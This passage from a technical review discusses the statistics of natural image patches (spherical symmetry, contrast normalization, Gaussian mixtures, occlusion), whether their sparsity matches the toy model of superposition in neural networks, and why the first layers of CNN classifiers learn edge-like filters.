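and the full density is the average of this expression over the two values of q. It depends on the responses only through y₁² + y₂², the squared distance from the origin, which no rotation changes. The cloud of points therefore looks the same after any rotation, as a Gaussian cloud does. A filter at angle θ returns √q · (g₁ cos θ + g₂ sin θ), and the sum in brackets is again a Gaussian with variance 1. Every filter has an excess kurtosis of 1.92, so a search for the heaviest tails has nothing to find,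 although every response is heavy-tailed. For the mixture of two Laplace sources, by contrast, the excess kurtosis ranged from 1.5 to 3 depending on the angle.

Distributions of this kind are called spherically symmetric, or elliptical before whitening. The Gaussian is the only spherically symmetric distribution with independent coordinates, so if whitened data are spherical and heavy-tailed, their coordinates must be dependent in every basis. Neural networks trained on elliptical data also fail to learn localized filters.

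The joint distribution of nearby pixels in photographs is close to elliptically symmetric. Lyu and Simoncelli (2009), in *Nonlinear Extraction of Independent Components of Natural Images Using Radial Gaussianization*, subtracted the local average from photographs and compared pairs of pixels. For nearby pixels, kurtosis after ICA was almost the same in every direction. For pixels 32 apart, kurtosis varied much more with direction, as it would for independent heavy-tailed variables.

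Lyu and Simoncelli also measured kurtosis along random directions for whole blocks, from 3 by 3 to 15 by 15 pixels. They compared each set of blocks with two artificial versions, one made exactly spherical and one with independent coefficients. The average kurtosis of the real blocks was similar to that of the spherical version and clearly higher than that of the independent one. But kurtosis varied somewhat more between directions in the real blocks than in the spherical version. The distribution of real blocks is therefore not perfectly spherical, which is why ICA finds consistent edge filters.

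### Dividing out the contrast

If a shared scale causes the dependence, dividing by an estimate of that scale should reduce it. Divisive normalization estimates the scale from neighbouring responses:

zᵢ = yᵢ / √(b + Σⱼ cⱼ yⱼ²).

The weights cⱼ are larger for neighbours that better predict the size of yᵢ, and the constant b represents the variance that the neighbours do not predict. With 100 neighbours that share one scale, the root mean square of their responses typically lies within about 7% of that scale. Dividing the responses by this root mean square leaves variables that are close to independent Gaussians.

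Schwartz and Simoncelli fitted the weights to collections of natural images and sounds, using the squares of the responses. After normalization, the spread of one response stayed roughly constant regardless of the size of the other. The model also reproduced several measurements from neurons without being fitted to them. For instance, when stripes fill the region a cell responds to, surrounding stripes suppress the cell more if they are parallel to those inside. Edges in photographs tend to continue in the same direction, so the model gives parallel neighbours larger weights and shows the same effect.

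Lyu and Simoncelli derived a different correction from the assumption that whitened patches are exactly spherical. Radial Gaussianization keeps the direction of the whitened vector and changes only its length r. The new length is

g(r) = F_G⁻¹(F(r)),

where F(r) is the fraction of patches with a length below r, and F_G is the same function for a Gaussian. A patch whose length is at the 90th percentile, for example, receives the length at the 90th percentile of the Gaussian. In the scale mixture above, this changes a length of 0.5 to 0.79 and a length of 3 to 2.53. Weak patches become stronger and strong ones weaker, and the result is exactly Gaussian, with independent coordinates.

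For pairs of pixels from ten photographs, PCA reduced the multi-information by roughly 20% at short distances, and ICA reduced it no further. Radial Gaussianization removed nearly all of it for pixels less than 16 apart. It could make more distant pairs more dependent, because distant pixels no longer share the same contrast and rescaling them together introduces a dependence. Its advantage also shrank as the blocks of pixels grew from 3 by 3 to 15 by 15.

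Lyu and Simoncelli compared the two corrections on 5 by 5 blocks from one photograph. Divisive normalization, with equal weights chosen to minimize multi-information, removed 0.17 bits per coefficient, and radial Gaussianization removed 0.26. Divisive normalization removed less partly because the length of a normalized block cannot exceed a fixed limit, while the length of a Gaussian vector has no limit.

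A spherical model ignores the shapes of the filters, so it cannot show what edge filters contribute once contrast is accounted for. In *The Conjoint Effect of Divisive Normalization and Orientation Selectivity on Redundancy Reduction*, Sinz and Bethge used a more general family of distributions, whose density depends on the sum of |yᵢ|ᵖ, where yᵢ are the filter responses and p is fitted to the data. The distribution is spherical at p = 2, but at other values the choice of filters matters. Sinz and Bethge compared three sets of filters on grey patches of 15 by 15 pixels, with and without a correction for contrast. Each filter in the baseline set was an equal mixture of all the ICA filters, designed to make the responses as close to Gaussian as possible.

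| Filters | Reduction without contrast correction | Reduction with contrast correction |
|---|---|---|
| Equal mixtures of ICA filters | 3.29 bits (91.0%) | 3.57 bits (98.6%) |
| Symmetric whitening | 3.36 bits (92.9%) | 3.59 bits (99.3%) |
| ICA | 3.41 bits (94.2%) | 3.62 bits (100%) |

The table lists reductions in redundancy per component, relative to the raw pixels. The percentages are relative to the largest reduction in the table, because the total redundancy is unknown. With the baseline filters, correcting for contrast reduced redundancy by a further 0.27 bits. Switching from the baseline to ICA filters reduced it by 0.12 bits without the correction and by only 0.05 bits with it.

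However, the small remaining gain was consistent across samples. Contrast explains most of the dependence that ICA misses, but Sinz and Bethge still obtained oriented edges when they optimized the filters together with the contrast correction, starting from a random basis. *Density Modeling of Images Using a Generalized Normalization Transformation* (Ballé, Laparra and Simoncelli, 2015) went further and optimized the linear filters, exponents and weights of such a normalization together on a database of photographs.

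### Patterns of contrast, textures and boundaries

As with loudness in sounds, a single scale cannot account for all the dependence. In a picture of wood grain, filters aligned with the grain have a larger variance than those at right angles to it. Karklin and Lewicki (2003), in *Learning higher-order structures in natural images*, therefore gave each coefficient its own scale, determined by a second layer:

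log λᵢ = Σⱼ Bᵢⱼ vⱼ.

As in Młynarski and McDermott's model of sound, each column of B is a pattern of larger and smaller scales, and vⱼ is how strongly that pattern applies to a patch. If every vⱼ is zero, all the scales equal 1 and the model reduces to ICA.

The first layer had 400 basis functions for patches of 20 by 20 pixels. The second layer had 100 patterns, and a patch typically used five to ten of them. Most of the patterns described where in the patch the contrast was high, which Karklin and Lewicki attribute to the many patches that show a small object against a fairly uniform background. One of these patterns made the coefficients on the lower left larger and those on the lower right smaller, or the reverse. Other patterns contrasted two orientations, or coarse and fine scales.

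Karklin and Lewicki had trained the first layer of their two-layer model separately with ICA. In a later study, *Is Early Vision Optimized for Extracting Higher-order Dependencies?*, they trained both layers together on unwhitened photographs. Ordinary sparse coding on the same images produced mostly filters for fine detail, nearly all with one bright and one dark side. The two-layer model learned filters over a wider range of scales and with more varied profiles. The features a model learns from photographs thus depend partly on whether it treats the features' coefficients as independent.

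In *Natural Images, Gaussian Mixtures and Dead Leaves*, Zoran and Weiss used a Gaussian mixture, which models each patch as a draw from one of several Gaussians, each with its own covariance matrix. PCA gives a separate set of additive patterns for each Gaussian, so the patches don't all share one basis. Zoran and Weiss trained their models on patches from one set of photographs and measured the log-likelihood they gave to about 1,000 patches from another.

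A mixture of just two Gaussians modeled 16 by 16 patches better than ICA. The two Gaussians had almost the same principal components, which resembled gratings, and their variances differed mainly by a constant factor, so the mixture had learned two levels of contrast. With about 16 Gaussians, it outperformed a scale mixture with 16 levels of contrast, so it had begun to describe something other than contrast.

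The full model had 200 Gaussians. The most common ones represented textures of different scales and orientations. Rarer ones represented boundaries, with most of the variation on one side of an edge across the patch. When Zoran and Weiss assigned each patch of a new photograph to its most likely Gaussian, the boundary patches were mostly on the borders of objects and the texture patches mostly inside them.

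This mixture equalled or outperformed every other model in the comparison. ICA was only slightly better than PCA filters with the same Laplace distribution for each response. A sparse code with twice as many basis functions as dimensions was slightly worse than one with the same number of each, so adding basis functions did not compensate for the false assumption of independence. *Mixtures of conditional Gaussian scale mixtures* (Theis, Hosseini and Bethge, September 2012) reported the best score in bits per pixel until then, using a model that combines scale mixtures and can cover whole images.

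### Objects that hide one another

Even a perfect measurement of independence would not show that basis functions correspond to things in the world. The linear model describes an image as a sum of patterns, but an opaque object blocks the light from whatever is behind it. Suppose a leaf of brightness 3 lies in front of a wall of brightness 5. The camera records 3, not 8. A linear model that keeps the wall in the sum must represent the leaf by −2, or by +2 if the wall has brightness 1. The leaf's coefficient depends on the brightness of the wall behind it, so the coefficients of the leaf and the wall cannot vary independently. Schwartz and Simoncelli gave occlusion as a reason to doubt that any sum of independent patterns could describe images.

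The dead leaves model simulates occlusion by dropping shapes of random sizes at random positions on a plane, where each new shape covers whatever lies beneath it, like leaves falling on the ground. With suitable sizes, the resulting images share several properties with photographs, including scale invariance, heavy-tailed filter responses and pairs of responses that grow and shrink together. Researchers disagree about how much occlusion itself contributes to such low-level image statistics, a debate that *Dead leaves and the dirty ground* (Zylberberg, Pfau and DeWeese, 2012) describes as heated.

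Zoran and Weiss built a simplified version for single patches. Some patches contain one texture, drawn from a scale mixture fitted to photographs, plus a random average brightness. In the others, a straight edge at a random angle and position separates two different textures, each with its own brightness and contrast. The model copies each pixel from one texture or the other instead of adding them.

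ICA learned almost the same oriented filters from these patches as from photographs. After whitening, textures from a scale mixture have the same distribution in every direction, so the oriented filters must come from the boundaries. The patches were not generated from independent edge coefficients, so finding edge filters in photographs is not evidence that photographs are sums of independent edges. ICA also assigned a much lower likelihood than a Gaussian mixture did to both these patches and photographs.

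The simplified model only partly accounts for the structure of photographs. Adding occlusion to its textures improved the fit to real 8 by 8 pixel patches by only about 0.1 bits per pixel. With occlusion, the model fit as well as a mixture of 32 Gaussians but significantly worse than a mixture of 200. Zoran and Weiss suggest that the textures may be too simple, or that real boundaries are more varied than straight edges.

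There is still a good case for linear codes, because they can describe images accurately and usefully without identifying their causes or having independent coefficients. Any invertible basis reproduces every patch exactly, whether or not the light from different objects adds together. Olshausen and Field's basis functions left an error of only 10% of the variance, with most coefficients small. A large edge coefficient can also indicate a boundary in the scene, even though the boundary arose because one object hid another.

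ICA's false assumption that the components are independent matters when the model generates patches instead of describing them. Eichhorn and colleagues drew independent coefficients from the ICA model and added up the basis functions weighted by them. These patches looked no more like pieces of photographs than patches made the same way with random whitening filters. Patches drawn from Zoran and Weiss's Gaussian mixture did contain recognizable textures and edges.

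## Whether image and sound statistics fit the toy model of superposition

ICA assumes independent coefficients, but photographs violate that assumption. The simplest model of superposition also assumes independent features, and it assumes that each feature is exactly zero most of the time. Image and sound coefficients fit this second assumption only loosely, because most of their small values are not exactly zero.

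### Storing five features in two dimensions

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained small networks on artificial features whose statistics they could set. Each of n features is active with probability p. An active feature takes a random value between 0 and 1, all equally likely, and an inactive one is zero. The features are independent. A layer with m dimensions, fewer than n, stores them as h = Wx. Column wᵢ of W is the direction of feature i, so the columns act as basis functions here, whereas in ICA the rows of W were filters. The network then tries to rebuild the features as

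x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b),

and training minimizes the squared error, weighted by how important each feature is. Before the ReLU, output i equals

‖wᵢ‖² xᵢ + Σⱼ (wᵢ · wⱼ) xⱼ + bᵢ,

where the sum runs over all the other features. This sum is the interference, and it vanishes only if the directions are orthogonal or the other features are zero.

Without the ReLU, such a network does best by keeping the m most important features and dropping the rest. Adding the ReLU makes the result depend on sparsity. Elhage and colleagues trained a network to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were always active, the network gave each of the two most important ones its own dimension. When each feature was zero 80% of the time, it stored four of them as two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five as the corners of a pentagon.

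The smallest case, two features in one dimension, shows why interference causes little error when features are sparse. In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) store the features as h = f₁ − f₂, where each is independently 1 with probability p and otherwise 0. The decoder returns ReLU(h) for the first feature and ReLU(−h) for the second. If only the first is active, h = 1 and the outputs are 1 and 0, because the ReLU removes the negative interference. The decoder fails only when both are active, which happens with probability p². Then h is 0 and both features are lost, so the expected squared error is 2p². Storing one feature perfectly and guessing the average value p for the other gives an expected squared error of p(1 − p). Sharing the dimension is therefore better whenever p is below one third. At p = 0.01 the errors are 0.0002 and 0.0099, a ratio of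 about 50.

This result depends on the ReLU. A linear decoder explains at most half of each feature's variance, however sparse the two features are. In larger layers, some interference is positive. A negative bias can remove this interference if it is small, but also shrinks the active features.

Elhage and colleagues expect real features to be sparse because many things in the world are rare. Most positions in an image don't contain a horizontal edge, a curve or a dog's head, and most words in a text don't refer to Martin Luther King. They trace the idea to research on natural images and cite Olshausen and Field's 1997 paper on overcomplete bases. But that research mostly measured heavy tails, which are not the same as rarity.

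### From kurtosis to activation probability

A formula in Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, connects the two. Suppose that a coefficient s equals a symmetric random variable z with probability p and is zero otherwise. Both E[s²] and E[s⁴] are then p times the corresponding moment of z, so

E[s⁴]/(E[s²])² = (1/p) · E[z⁴]/(E[z²])².

If z is uniform between −a and a, its variance is a²/3 and its fourth moment is a⁴/5, and the ratio on the right is 9/5. The excess kurtosis of s is therefore

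1.8/p − 3.

Bell and Sejnowski's ICA responses have a mean excess kurtosis of 10.04, which corresponds to a coefficient that is active about 14% of the time (p ≈ 0.14). Olshausen and Field's figure of 20 corresponds to about 8%. A coefficient that was active 1% of the time would have an excess kurtosis of 177.

Taken at face value, a p of 0.14 would be low enough for some superposition. In the two-feature example, sharing a dimension gives an error of 0.04, compared with 0.12 for storing one feature alone. This p also lies between the values that gave Elhage and colleagues opposite pairs (0.2) and a pentagon (0.1). But about 20 of the 144 coefficients of a patch would be active together, so this is not the regime where features are active one at a time.

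The estimate of p depends heavily on the assumed distribution of the nonzero values. An excess kurtosis of 10.04 gives p ≈ 0.08 if they are always +1 or −1, 0.23 if they are Gaussian, and 0.46 if they follow a Laplace distribution. The formula also misleads for variables that are almost never zero. For example, filter responses to sounds whose loudness has an exponential distribution have an excess kurtosis of 6, which the formula converts to p = 0.2.

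Counting zero coefficients does not settle the question either, because the inference procedure creates the zeros. For example, Olshausen and colleagues chose the share of nonzero coefficients when they set the penalty for their overcomplete dictionaries.

The signs also differ, since the toy model's features are never negative, whereas ICA coefficients of photographs are positive about as often as they are negative. One could split each coefficient into a positive and a negative part and call these two features, each active 7% of the time. They are never active together, so one dimension can store both without error, but that dimension just holds the original coefficient, so this would count as two features per dimension without any compression. The sparsest coefficients for speech fit the model better, because their long tail is on one side and many are close to being either clearly present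 or absent.

### Why Laplace coefficients are hard to compress

The difference between small and zero matters most when many coefficients have to fit in few dimensions. Gribonval, Cevher and Davies (2011), in *Compressible Distributions for High-dimensional Statistics*, calculated how much of the energy (the sum of squares) of a long list of independent Laplace coefficients is in the largest ones. The largest fraction κ carries the share

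κ · (1 + ln(1/κ) + ½ (ln(1/κ))²).

For κ = 0.1 this is 0.1 · (1 + 2.30 + 2.65), or about 60%. The table compares this share with the shares for a Gaussian and for a variable that is zero 70% of the time and otherwise uniform. The second variable has the same excess kurtosis as the Laplace distribution.

| Coefficients kept | Gaussian | Laplace | Zero or uniform, p = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest 1% | 8% | 16% | 10% |
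| Largest 10% | 44% | 60% | 70% |
| Largest 30% | 78% | 88% | 100% |

The Laplace distribution has the most extreme values, so it leads in the first row. But it also has many moderate values, so leaving out the smallest 70% of the coefficients loses 12% of its energy, compared with none for the distribution in the last column.

Compressed sensing is the theory of recovering a sparse vector from fewer measurements than it has entries, where each measurement is a weighted sum of the entries. Recovering n features from a layer with m dimensions is the same problem. If only k of the n entries are nonzero, about k log(n/k) random measurements are enough to recover the vector exactly. Gribonval and colleagues asked whether a similar result holds when the entries are independent Laplace variables.

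They compared two ways of recovering the entries. Least squares picks the vector with the smallest sum of squares that fits the measurements, without using sparsity. The other method uses an oracle that reveals which entries are largest, then estimates those and sets the rest to zero. For Laplace entries, least squares has the smaller error whenever m is below about 15% of n, though it still does poorly in that range because it misses a share 1 − m/n of the energy, which is at least 85%. The oracle method's error falls to a tenth of the energy only when m exceeds 70% of n. The many small entries it ignores still contribute to every measurement and so distort its estimates of the large ones.

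Gribonval and colleagues explain that the |s| penalty works well when the true coefficients are compressible, because it favours solutions with zeros. The penalty corresponds to a Laplace prior, but its success does not imply that coefficients drawn from that prior are compressible.

Compressibility depends on the tails. If a distribution has no lump of probability at zero and a finite fourth moment, there is always a ratio m/n below which least squares beats the oracle. Any such distribution with a finite kurtosis, however high, is therefore incompressible in this sense. If the variance is infinite, minimizing the sum of |s| recovers the vector with a relative error that goes to zero as n grows, at any fixed ratio m/n. One family with both kinds of member has the density

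p(s) ∝ (1 + |s|)^(−r).

Its variance is infinite for r up to 3, and its fourth moment is finite for r above 5. For r between 3 and 5, the oracle still beats least squares when there are few measurements.

Gribonval and colleagues then fitted distributions to image patches from 8 by 8 to 256 by 256 pixels, described by wavelets and by cosine waves. The sorted sizes of the wavelet coefficients matched this family with r = 2.69, which would make large images compressible. A density proportional to exp(−|s|^0.7), before scaling, fitted the histogram of the smallest patches well but fitted less well as patches grew. It still fitted the small coefficients at every patch size, so a density can appear to match a histogram well while fitting poorly for the large coefficients, which matter for compression.

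The favourable result for images does not carry over to ICA coefficients. Gribonval and colleagues tuned r by hand and pooled coefficients from coarse and fine scales. Since power in photographs falls with frequency, the coarse coefficients are much larger than the fine ones, and this alone lengthens the tail of the pooled distribution. Whitening removes that difference in size. They also acknowledge that real coefficients are not independent, and they analysed no sounds.

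### What small values do in a layer

A single ReLU layer is a weaker decoder than the methods of compressed sensing, and it recovers small values especially poorly. If interference can add 0.05 to an output, then an output of 0.05 could come from a feature with that value or from interference alone. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by allowing only the feature values 0 and 1, and studies when ReLU(WᵀWx + b) is positive for exactly the active features.

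In m dimensions, even a very large set of directions can have overlaps of only about 1/√m. With k active features, the interference is at most about k/√m, which is small compared with 1 if k is well below √m. Ivanitskiy and colleagues proved that, for suitable directions, every pattern of up to order √m active features can be recovered. If the active features are chosen independently at random, positive and negative overlaps partly cancel, and recovery can work even when the expected number of active features is of order m/log n. Both guarantees require most features to be exactly zero, so they don't cover Laplace-distributed coefficients, which are almost never zero.

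Exact zeros are not always necessary, however. Scherlis and colleagues studied a network whose task is to compute a weighted sum of squares, y = Σ vᵢxᵢ², from m weighted sums of the features. The features are independent, with mean 0, variance 1 and fourth moment k. The expected loss is

(k − 1) Σᵢ (‖wᵢ‖² − vᵢ)² + 2 Σ (wᵢ · wⱼ)²,

where the second sum covers all pairs of different features. The first term is the error in the weight of each feature, and the second is the cost of interference. A larger k makes the first term more important, so it becomes worthwhile to represent more features and accept some overlap. If k is at most 3, the value for a Gaussian, each feature gets a whole dimension or none. Above 3, features of intermediate importance share dimensions. The most important feature in the shared group can be up to (k − 1)/2 times as important as the least important one. This factor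 is 2.5 for Laplace features, 6 for the kurtosis of Bell and Sejnowski's responses and about 90 for uniform features active 1% of the time.

This is the best case for heavy-tailed coefficients, but it relies on independence. Suppose instead that the features are Gaussian variables multiplied by one shared random scale, the simplest model of contrast. Let c be the average of xᵢ²xⱼ² for two different features, which is 1 if they are independent and larger if they share a scale. The same calculation then gives

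2c Σᵢ (‖wᵢ‖² − vᵢ)² + 2c Σ (wᵢ · wⱼ)² + (c − 1)(Σᵢ (‖wᵢ‖² − vᵢ))².

The first two terms have equal weights, as they do for independent Gaussian features, and the third depends only on the sum of the squared lengths. The best solution again gives each of the m most important features its own dimension and drops the others. So heavy tails that come entirely from shared contrast don't favor superposition in this model, however high the kurtosis. Real patches lie between the shared-scale case and independence, and Lyu and Simoncelli found that small blocks of pixels are closer to the shared-scale case. A kurtosis of 10.04 therefore probably overstates how much a network of this kind would gain by sharing dimensions.

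### Features that are active together

In the two-feature example, the error from sharing a dimension depends on how often both features are active, which is p² only if they are independent. Suppose half of all patches are smooth and contain neither feature. To keep p at 0.14, each feature must be active in 28% of the other patches. If the features are independent within those patches, both are active in 3.9% of all patches instead of 2%. If they are always active together, storing them in opposite directions loses both whenever they occur.

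Elhage and colleagues trained networks on features that switched on and off together but took independent values. When the networks had enough dimensions, they represented these features in orthogonal directions. With fewer dimensions, they placed the features side by side, so that the interference between them was positive. With fewer still, they merged each pair into its principal component, (a + b)/√2, and lost the difference between the two. Features that were never active together ended up in opposite directions.

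The number of merged pairs depended on sparsity. With three pairs in two dimensions, all six features survived if each pair was active less than about 5% of the time. Between 5% and 15%, one pair merged, and above 25%, all three did. The estimate of 0.14 for photographs falls in the range where one pair merged, but real image coefficients are less tightly linked than these pairs, so the comparison is only rough.

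Interference between correlated features can also help reconstruct them, which Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) call constructive interference in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*. If two features always have the same value f, a network can store both in one dimension with weight 1/√2. Each output then receives f/2 from its own feature and f/2 from the other, which adds up to the correct value without a ReLU. In general, if the features vary only within an m-dimensional subspace, a linear network can reconstruct them all, with interference supplying the missing part of each one. Its squared weights add up to only m, whereas filtering out interference with a ReLU requires squared weights that total about one per feature. Weight decay, a common training penalty on large weights, therefore favours the constructive solution.

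Prieto and colleagues tested this on text. Their features were 10,000 common words, each marked present or absent in a passage of Wikipedia. With 200 dimensions, words with related meanings formed clusters. The clusters weakened at 800 dimensions but came back when training included weight decay. The twelve months formed a circle, and a linear decoder recovered 98% of their variance. "Beatles" was almost impossible to recover when it was the only word present, but in 81% of the passages that contained it, the other words improved its reconstruction. Both mechanisms operated in the same network. At 800 dimensions, a linear decoder could recover 522 of the most frequent words to the chosen standard, and another 4,073 needed a nonlinear one.

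Image coefficients probably would not benefit in the same way. Constructive interference depends on correlations, and ICA coefficients are uncorrelated even when they share contrast. Passing them through a ReLU creates some correlation, since two strong responses can no longer have opposite signs. In the scale mixture used earlier, with a squared scale of 0.2 or 1.8, the correlation between two rectified responses is only 0.09. For 144 such responses, the leading principal component, which is overall contrast, would carry about 9% of the variance. The features of voiced speech are a better candidate, because their coefficients in Młynarski and McDermott's model are never negative, and many harmonics rise and fall together.

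*Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders* (Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner, 2026) gives the most general bound on the benefit of superposition. It replaces the ReLU with an odd power, such as the cube, so that features can have either sign, and measures the benefit as the reduction in squared error compared with an output of all zeros. With orthogonal directions in m dimensions, this reduction is of order pm. With superposition and the cube, it can reach order pm³ if p is below about 1/m³ (0.001 for ten dimensions). At higher p, it cannot exceed order m. Superposition can therefore improve on orthogonal storage by a factor of at most about 1/p, which is 7 at p = 0.14 and 100 at p = 0.01, apart from constants that the proof does not determine.

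The limit of order m holds for any dependence between the features' on-off patterns, including a shared contrast switch. But the proof requires the nonzero values to be independent of which features are active and to have light tails, similar to a Gaussian's, which excludes Laplace values. The guarantee that superposition achieves a benefit assumes independent features, so for dependent features the theory gives an upper limit on the gain but doesn't guarantee that there is one.

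Dependence also affects how to interpret a trained layer. *Spectral Superposition* (Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes features that share dimensions because they rarely occur together from features that share them because they are related, such as the days of the week. An analyst would like to undo the first kind of sharing, which is a form of compression, but undoing the second would discard information about the data. Sparse autoencoders return a list of separate directions in both cases. If harmonics of one voice shared a subspace because they rise and fall together, that sharing would be of the second kind.

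### From patches to the features of a network

All these estimates concern coefficients used to reconstruct small pieces of images and sounds, but a trained network does not have to reconstruct its input. ICA finds as many components as a patch has dimensions, so a layer of the same width can store them without superposition. The toy model applies when a layer has to store more features than it has dimensions. Most of those features may be more complex properties, such as a curve or a dog's head, which are nonlinear functions of the pixels.

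Such properties could be much sparser than edges. A dog's head is absent from most photographs, and when it is absent its value is exactly zero, not just small. ReLUs in the network can also produce exact zeros from inputs that contain no zeros. But properties of objects may depend on one another more strongly than edges do, since fur, ears and eyes tend to appear together. The kurtosis of edge coefficients is weak evidence about either possibility.

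The sparsity of image and sound coefficients is thus evidence about network features only by analogy. It shows that one useful description of natural data has heavy-tailed coefficients, which makes it plausible that others do too. To find out whether a trained network's features are rare and independent enough for superposition, researchers have to measure them directly, as some have done in the image classifier InceptionV1.

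## The first layer of image classifiers, and training on artificial images

The first layer is the easiest part of an image network to compare with ICA, because each of its units applies a linear filter to a small patch of pixels. Image classifiers learn these filters without any penalty on activity or reward for independence, but many of the filters look like those that sparse coding and ICA find in photographs.

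### The filters of AlexNet and its successors

A convolutional network applies each first-layer filter at many positions across the image and usually passes the responses through a ReLU. Later layers apply filters to the outputs of earlier ones. Gradient descent trains the network by repeatedly changing every weight a little in the direction that lowers the classification error.

*ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) presented AlexNet, a network that learned to sort 1.3 million photographs into 1,000 classes. The photographs came from ImageNet, a large labelled collection that most of the later experiments also use. AlexNet has five convolutional layers and 60 million parameters. Its first guess was wrong for 39.7% of the test images, a considerably lower error rate than that of any earlier system. Its first layer has 96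 filters, each covering 11 by 11 pixels in three colours. A picture of the filters in Dive into Deep Learning's *AlexNet and Learned Image Representations* shows oriented edges, gratings of various frequencies, and blobs that contrast two colours.

Later networks learned much the same filters. *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?* (Yosinski, Clune and colleagues, 2014) reports that Gabor-like filters and colour blobs are so common that researchers who get anything else from training on photographs suspect a software bug or badly chosen settings. It cites networks with different goals, including one that models the probability of images and one that learns sparse representations.

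Yosinski and colleagues also tested whether early filters depend on the classes a network is trained on. They split ImageNet at random into two sets of 500 classes and trained a network on each. They then copied the first layers of one network into a new one, froze them, and trained the remaining layers on the other 500 classes. Accuracy hardly dropped when they copied one or two layers, dropped slightly with three, and dropped more clearly with four or more.

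Other researchers forced the first layer to consist of Gabor functions and trained only their parameters. In *GaborNet* (2019), a version of AlexNet with this restriction was almost exactly as accurate as the original after training. *Gabor Layers Enhance Network Robustness* (2019) also found accuracies close to normal on several collections of images. But when *Emergence of Lie symmetries in functional architectures learned by CNNs* (2021) fitted Gabor functions to the first layer of a network trained without this restriction, some filters had more complex shapes, neither Gabor-like nor simple blobs.

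These filters might appear because edges and colour contrasts help to recognize objects, or because gradient descent learns the statistics of image patches whatever the task is. Brito and Gerstner found that many different learning rules led to Gabor-like filters, which makes the second explanation plausible, but they did not test it on a classifier.

### The energy profile

Chowers and Weiss (2022), in *What do CNNs Learn in the First Layer and Why?*, tested both explanations by comparing whole sets of filters. Let u₁, u₂, … be the principal components of the image patches and w₁, …, w_K the filters of the first layer. The energy profile of the layer is the list of numbers eᵢ, where

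eᵢ² = (1/K) Σₖ (wₖ · uᵢ)².

Each eᵢ is the root mean square response of the filters to one principal component. The principal components of photographs are close to gratings, so the profile describes how sensitive the layer as a whole is to each spatial frequency. Many networks use first-layer filters of 3 by 3 pixels in three colours, so their profiles have 27 numbers.

Chowers and Weiss measured the similarity of two layers by the correlation between their profiles. Most of their experiments used VGG11, a common convolutional classifier, which they compared with ResNet18. The images came from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which contain small photographs in 10 and 100 classes, and from CelebA, a set of photographs of faces.

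| Profiles compared | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG11 from different random starts | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| VGG11 and ResNet18 | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| VGG11 with true and with random labels | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| VGG11 before and after training | −0.13 | −0.04 | −0.18 |

Changing the number of filters in the first layer also made little difference, with a correlation of 0.98. The random starting filters were about equally sensitive to all frequencies. After training, the layer was most sensitive to intermediate frequencies and much less sensitive to very low and very high ones.

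High correlations are fairly easy to reach with 27 numbers that rise to a single peak, so the practical difference between 0.80 and 0.99 may be larger than it looks. The comparison with the starting filters shows at least that training produces the peak.

### Random labels and frozen filters

When Chowers and Weiss gave every training image a random class (third row of the table), the first layer learned nearly the same profile as with true labels. A large network can memorize random labels, but no property of the objects helps it do so. The result is therefore hard to reconcile with the idea that the profile peaks at intermediate frequencies because the first layer is adapted to recognizing objects. Such an adaptation would otherwise make sense, because high frequencies are often noisy and low frequencies vary with the lighting.

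In a second test, Chowers and Weiss gave VGG networks random first-layer filters and froze them, so only the later layers could learn. On CIFAR-10, the deeper networks reached practically the same accuracy and error as networks that trained every layer. Freezing the first layer mattered more in shallower networks. They concluded that later layers can compensate for random filters, and that the usual profile is not needed for a low training error.

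In AlexNet trained on ImageNet, however, random layers lowered accuracy. Yosinski and colleagues found that accuracy fell quickly with one or two random layers and almost to chance with three. In *A critical analysis of self-supervision*, Asano, Rupprecht and Vedaldi (2019) froze the first two layers at random values, and accuracy fell from 59.4% to 42.6%.

Filter size probably explains part of this difference. A VGG network typically has 64 first-layer filters for the 27 numbers in a 3 by 3 colour patch, so even random filters preserve nearly all the information, and the next layer can recombine their responses. AlexNet has only 96 filters for the 363 numbers in an 11 by 11 colour patch, so it has to discard most of the possible patterns, and random filters discard them regardless of which ones matter. Learned filters can therefore be useful to a classifier, but the random-label test shows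 that they would develop the same energy profile even if they weren't useful.

### Why gradient descent approaches whitening

To explain the profile, Chowers and Weiss analysed a network simple enough to solve exactly. It has one layer of filters and no ReLU. Its output is the sum of all the filter responses, averaged over the image, and training minimizes the squared difference between this output and a numerical label. Because the network adds the responses, a small change to any one filter has the same effect on the error as the same change to any other, so all the filters change by the same amount at every training step.

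Let a be the size of this shared change along one principal component, and let λ² be the variance of the patches along that component. Let b be the average product of the component and the label. If η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the steps, each step replaces a by

a + η(b − λ²a),

apart from constants. After t steps from a = 0, the result is

a = b · [1 − (1 − ηλ²)ᵗ] / λ².

If labels and components are uncorrelated, b would be zero for an infinite collection of images. In a finite collection, b has a small random value, whose typical size is proportional to λ because a component that varies more also gives larger chance products with the labels. Replacing b by λ gives the energy profile, provided that the starting weights are small:

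e ∝ [1 − (1 − ηλ²)ᵗ] / λ.

The labels no longer appear in the formula, which depends only on the variances of the patches, the learning rate and the number of steps. In this model, the network fits accidental correlations between images and labels, and the sizes of these correlations depend on the statistics of the images.

For a learning rate of 0.005 and three components with variances of 100, 1 and 0.01, the formula gives these sensitivities:

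| Steps | λ² = 100 | λ² = 1 | λ² = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.005 | 0.0005 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.39 | 0.05 |
| 1,000 | 0.10 | 0.99 | 0.49 |
| Limit | 0.10 | 1 | 10 |

Sensitivity to the strongest component reaches its final value of 1/λ = 0.1 within the first 100 steps. Sensitivity to the weakest component is only 0.05 at step 100 and 0.49 at step 1,000, but its limit is 10. In the limit, sensitivity is inversely proportional to λ, so each component contributes equally to the variance of the responses, as whitening requires. Before then, only the stronger components are balanced in this way.

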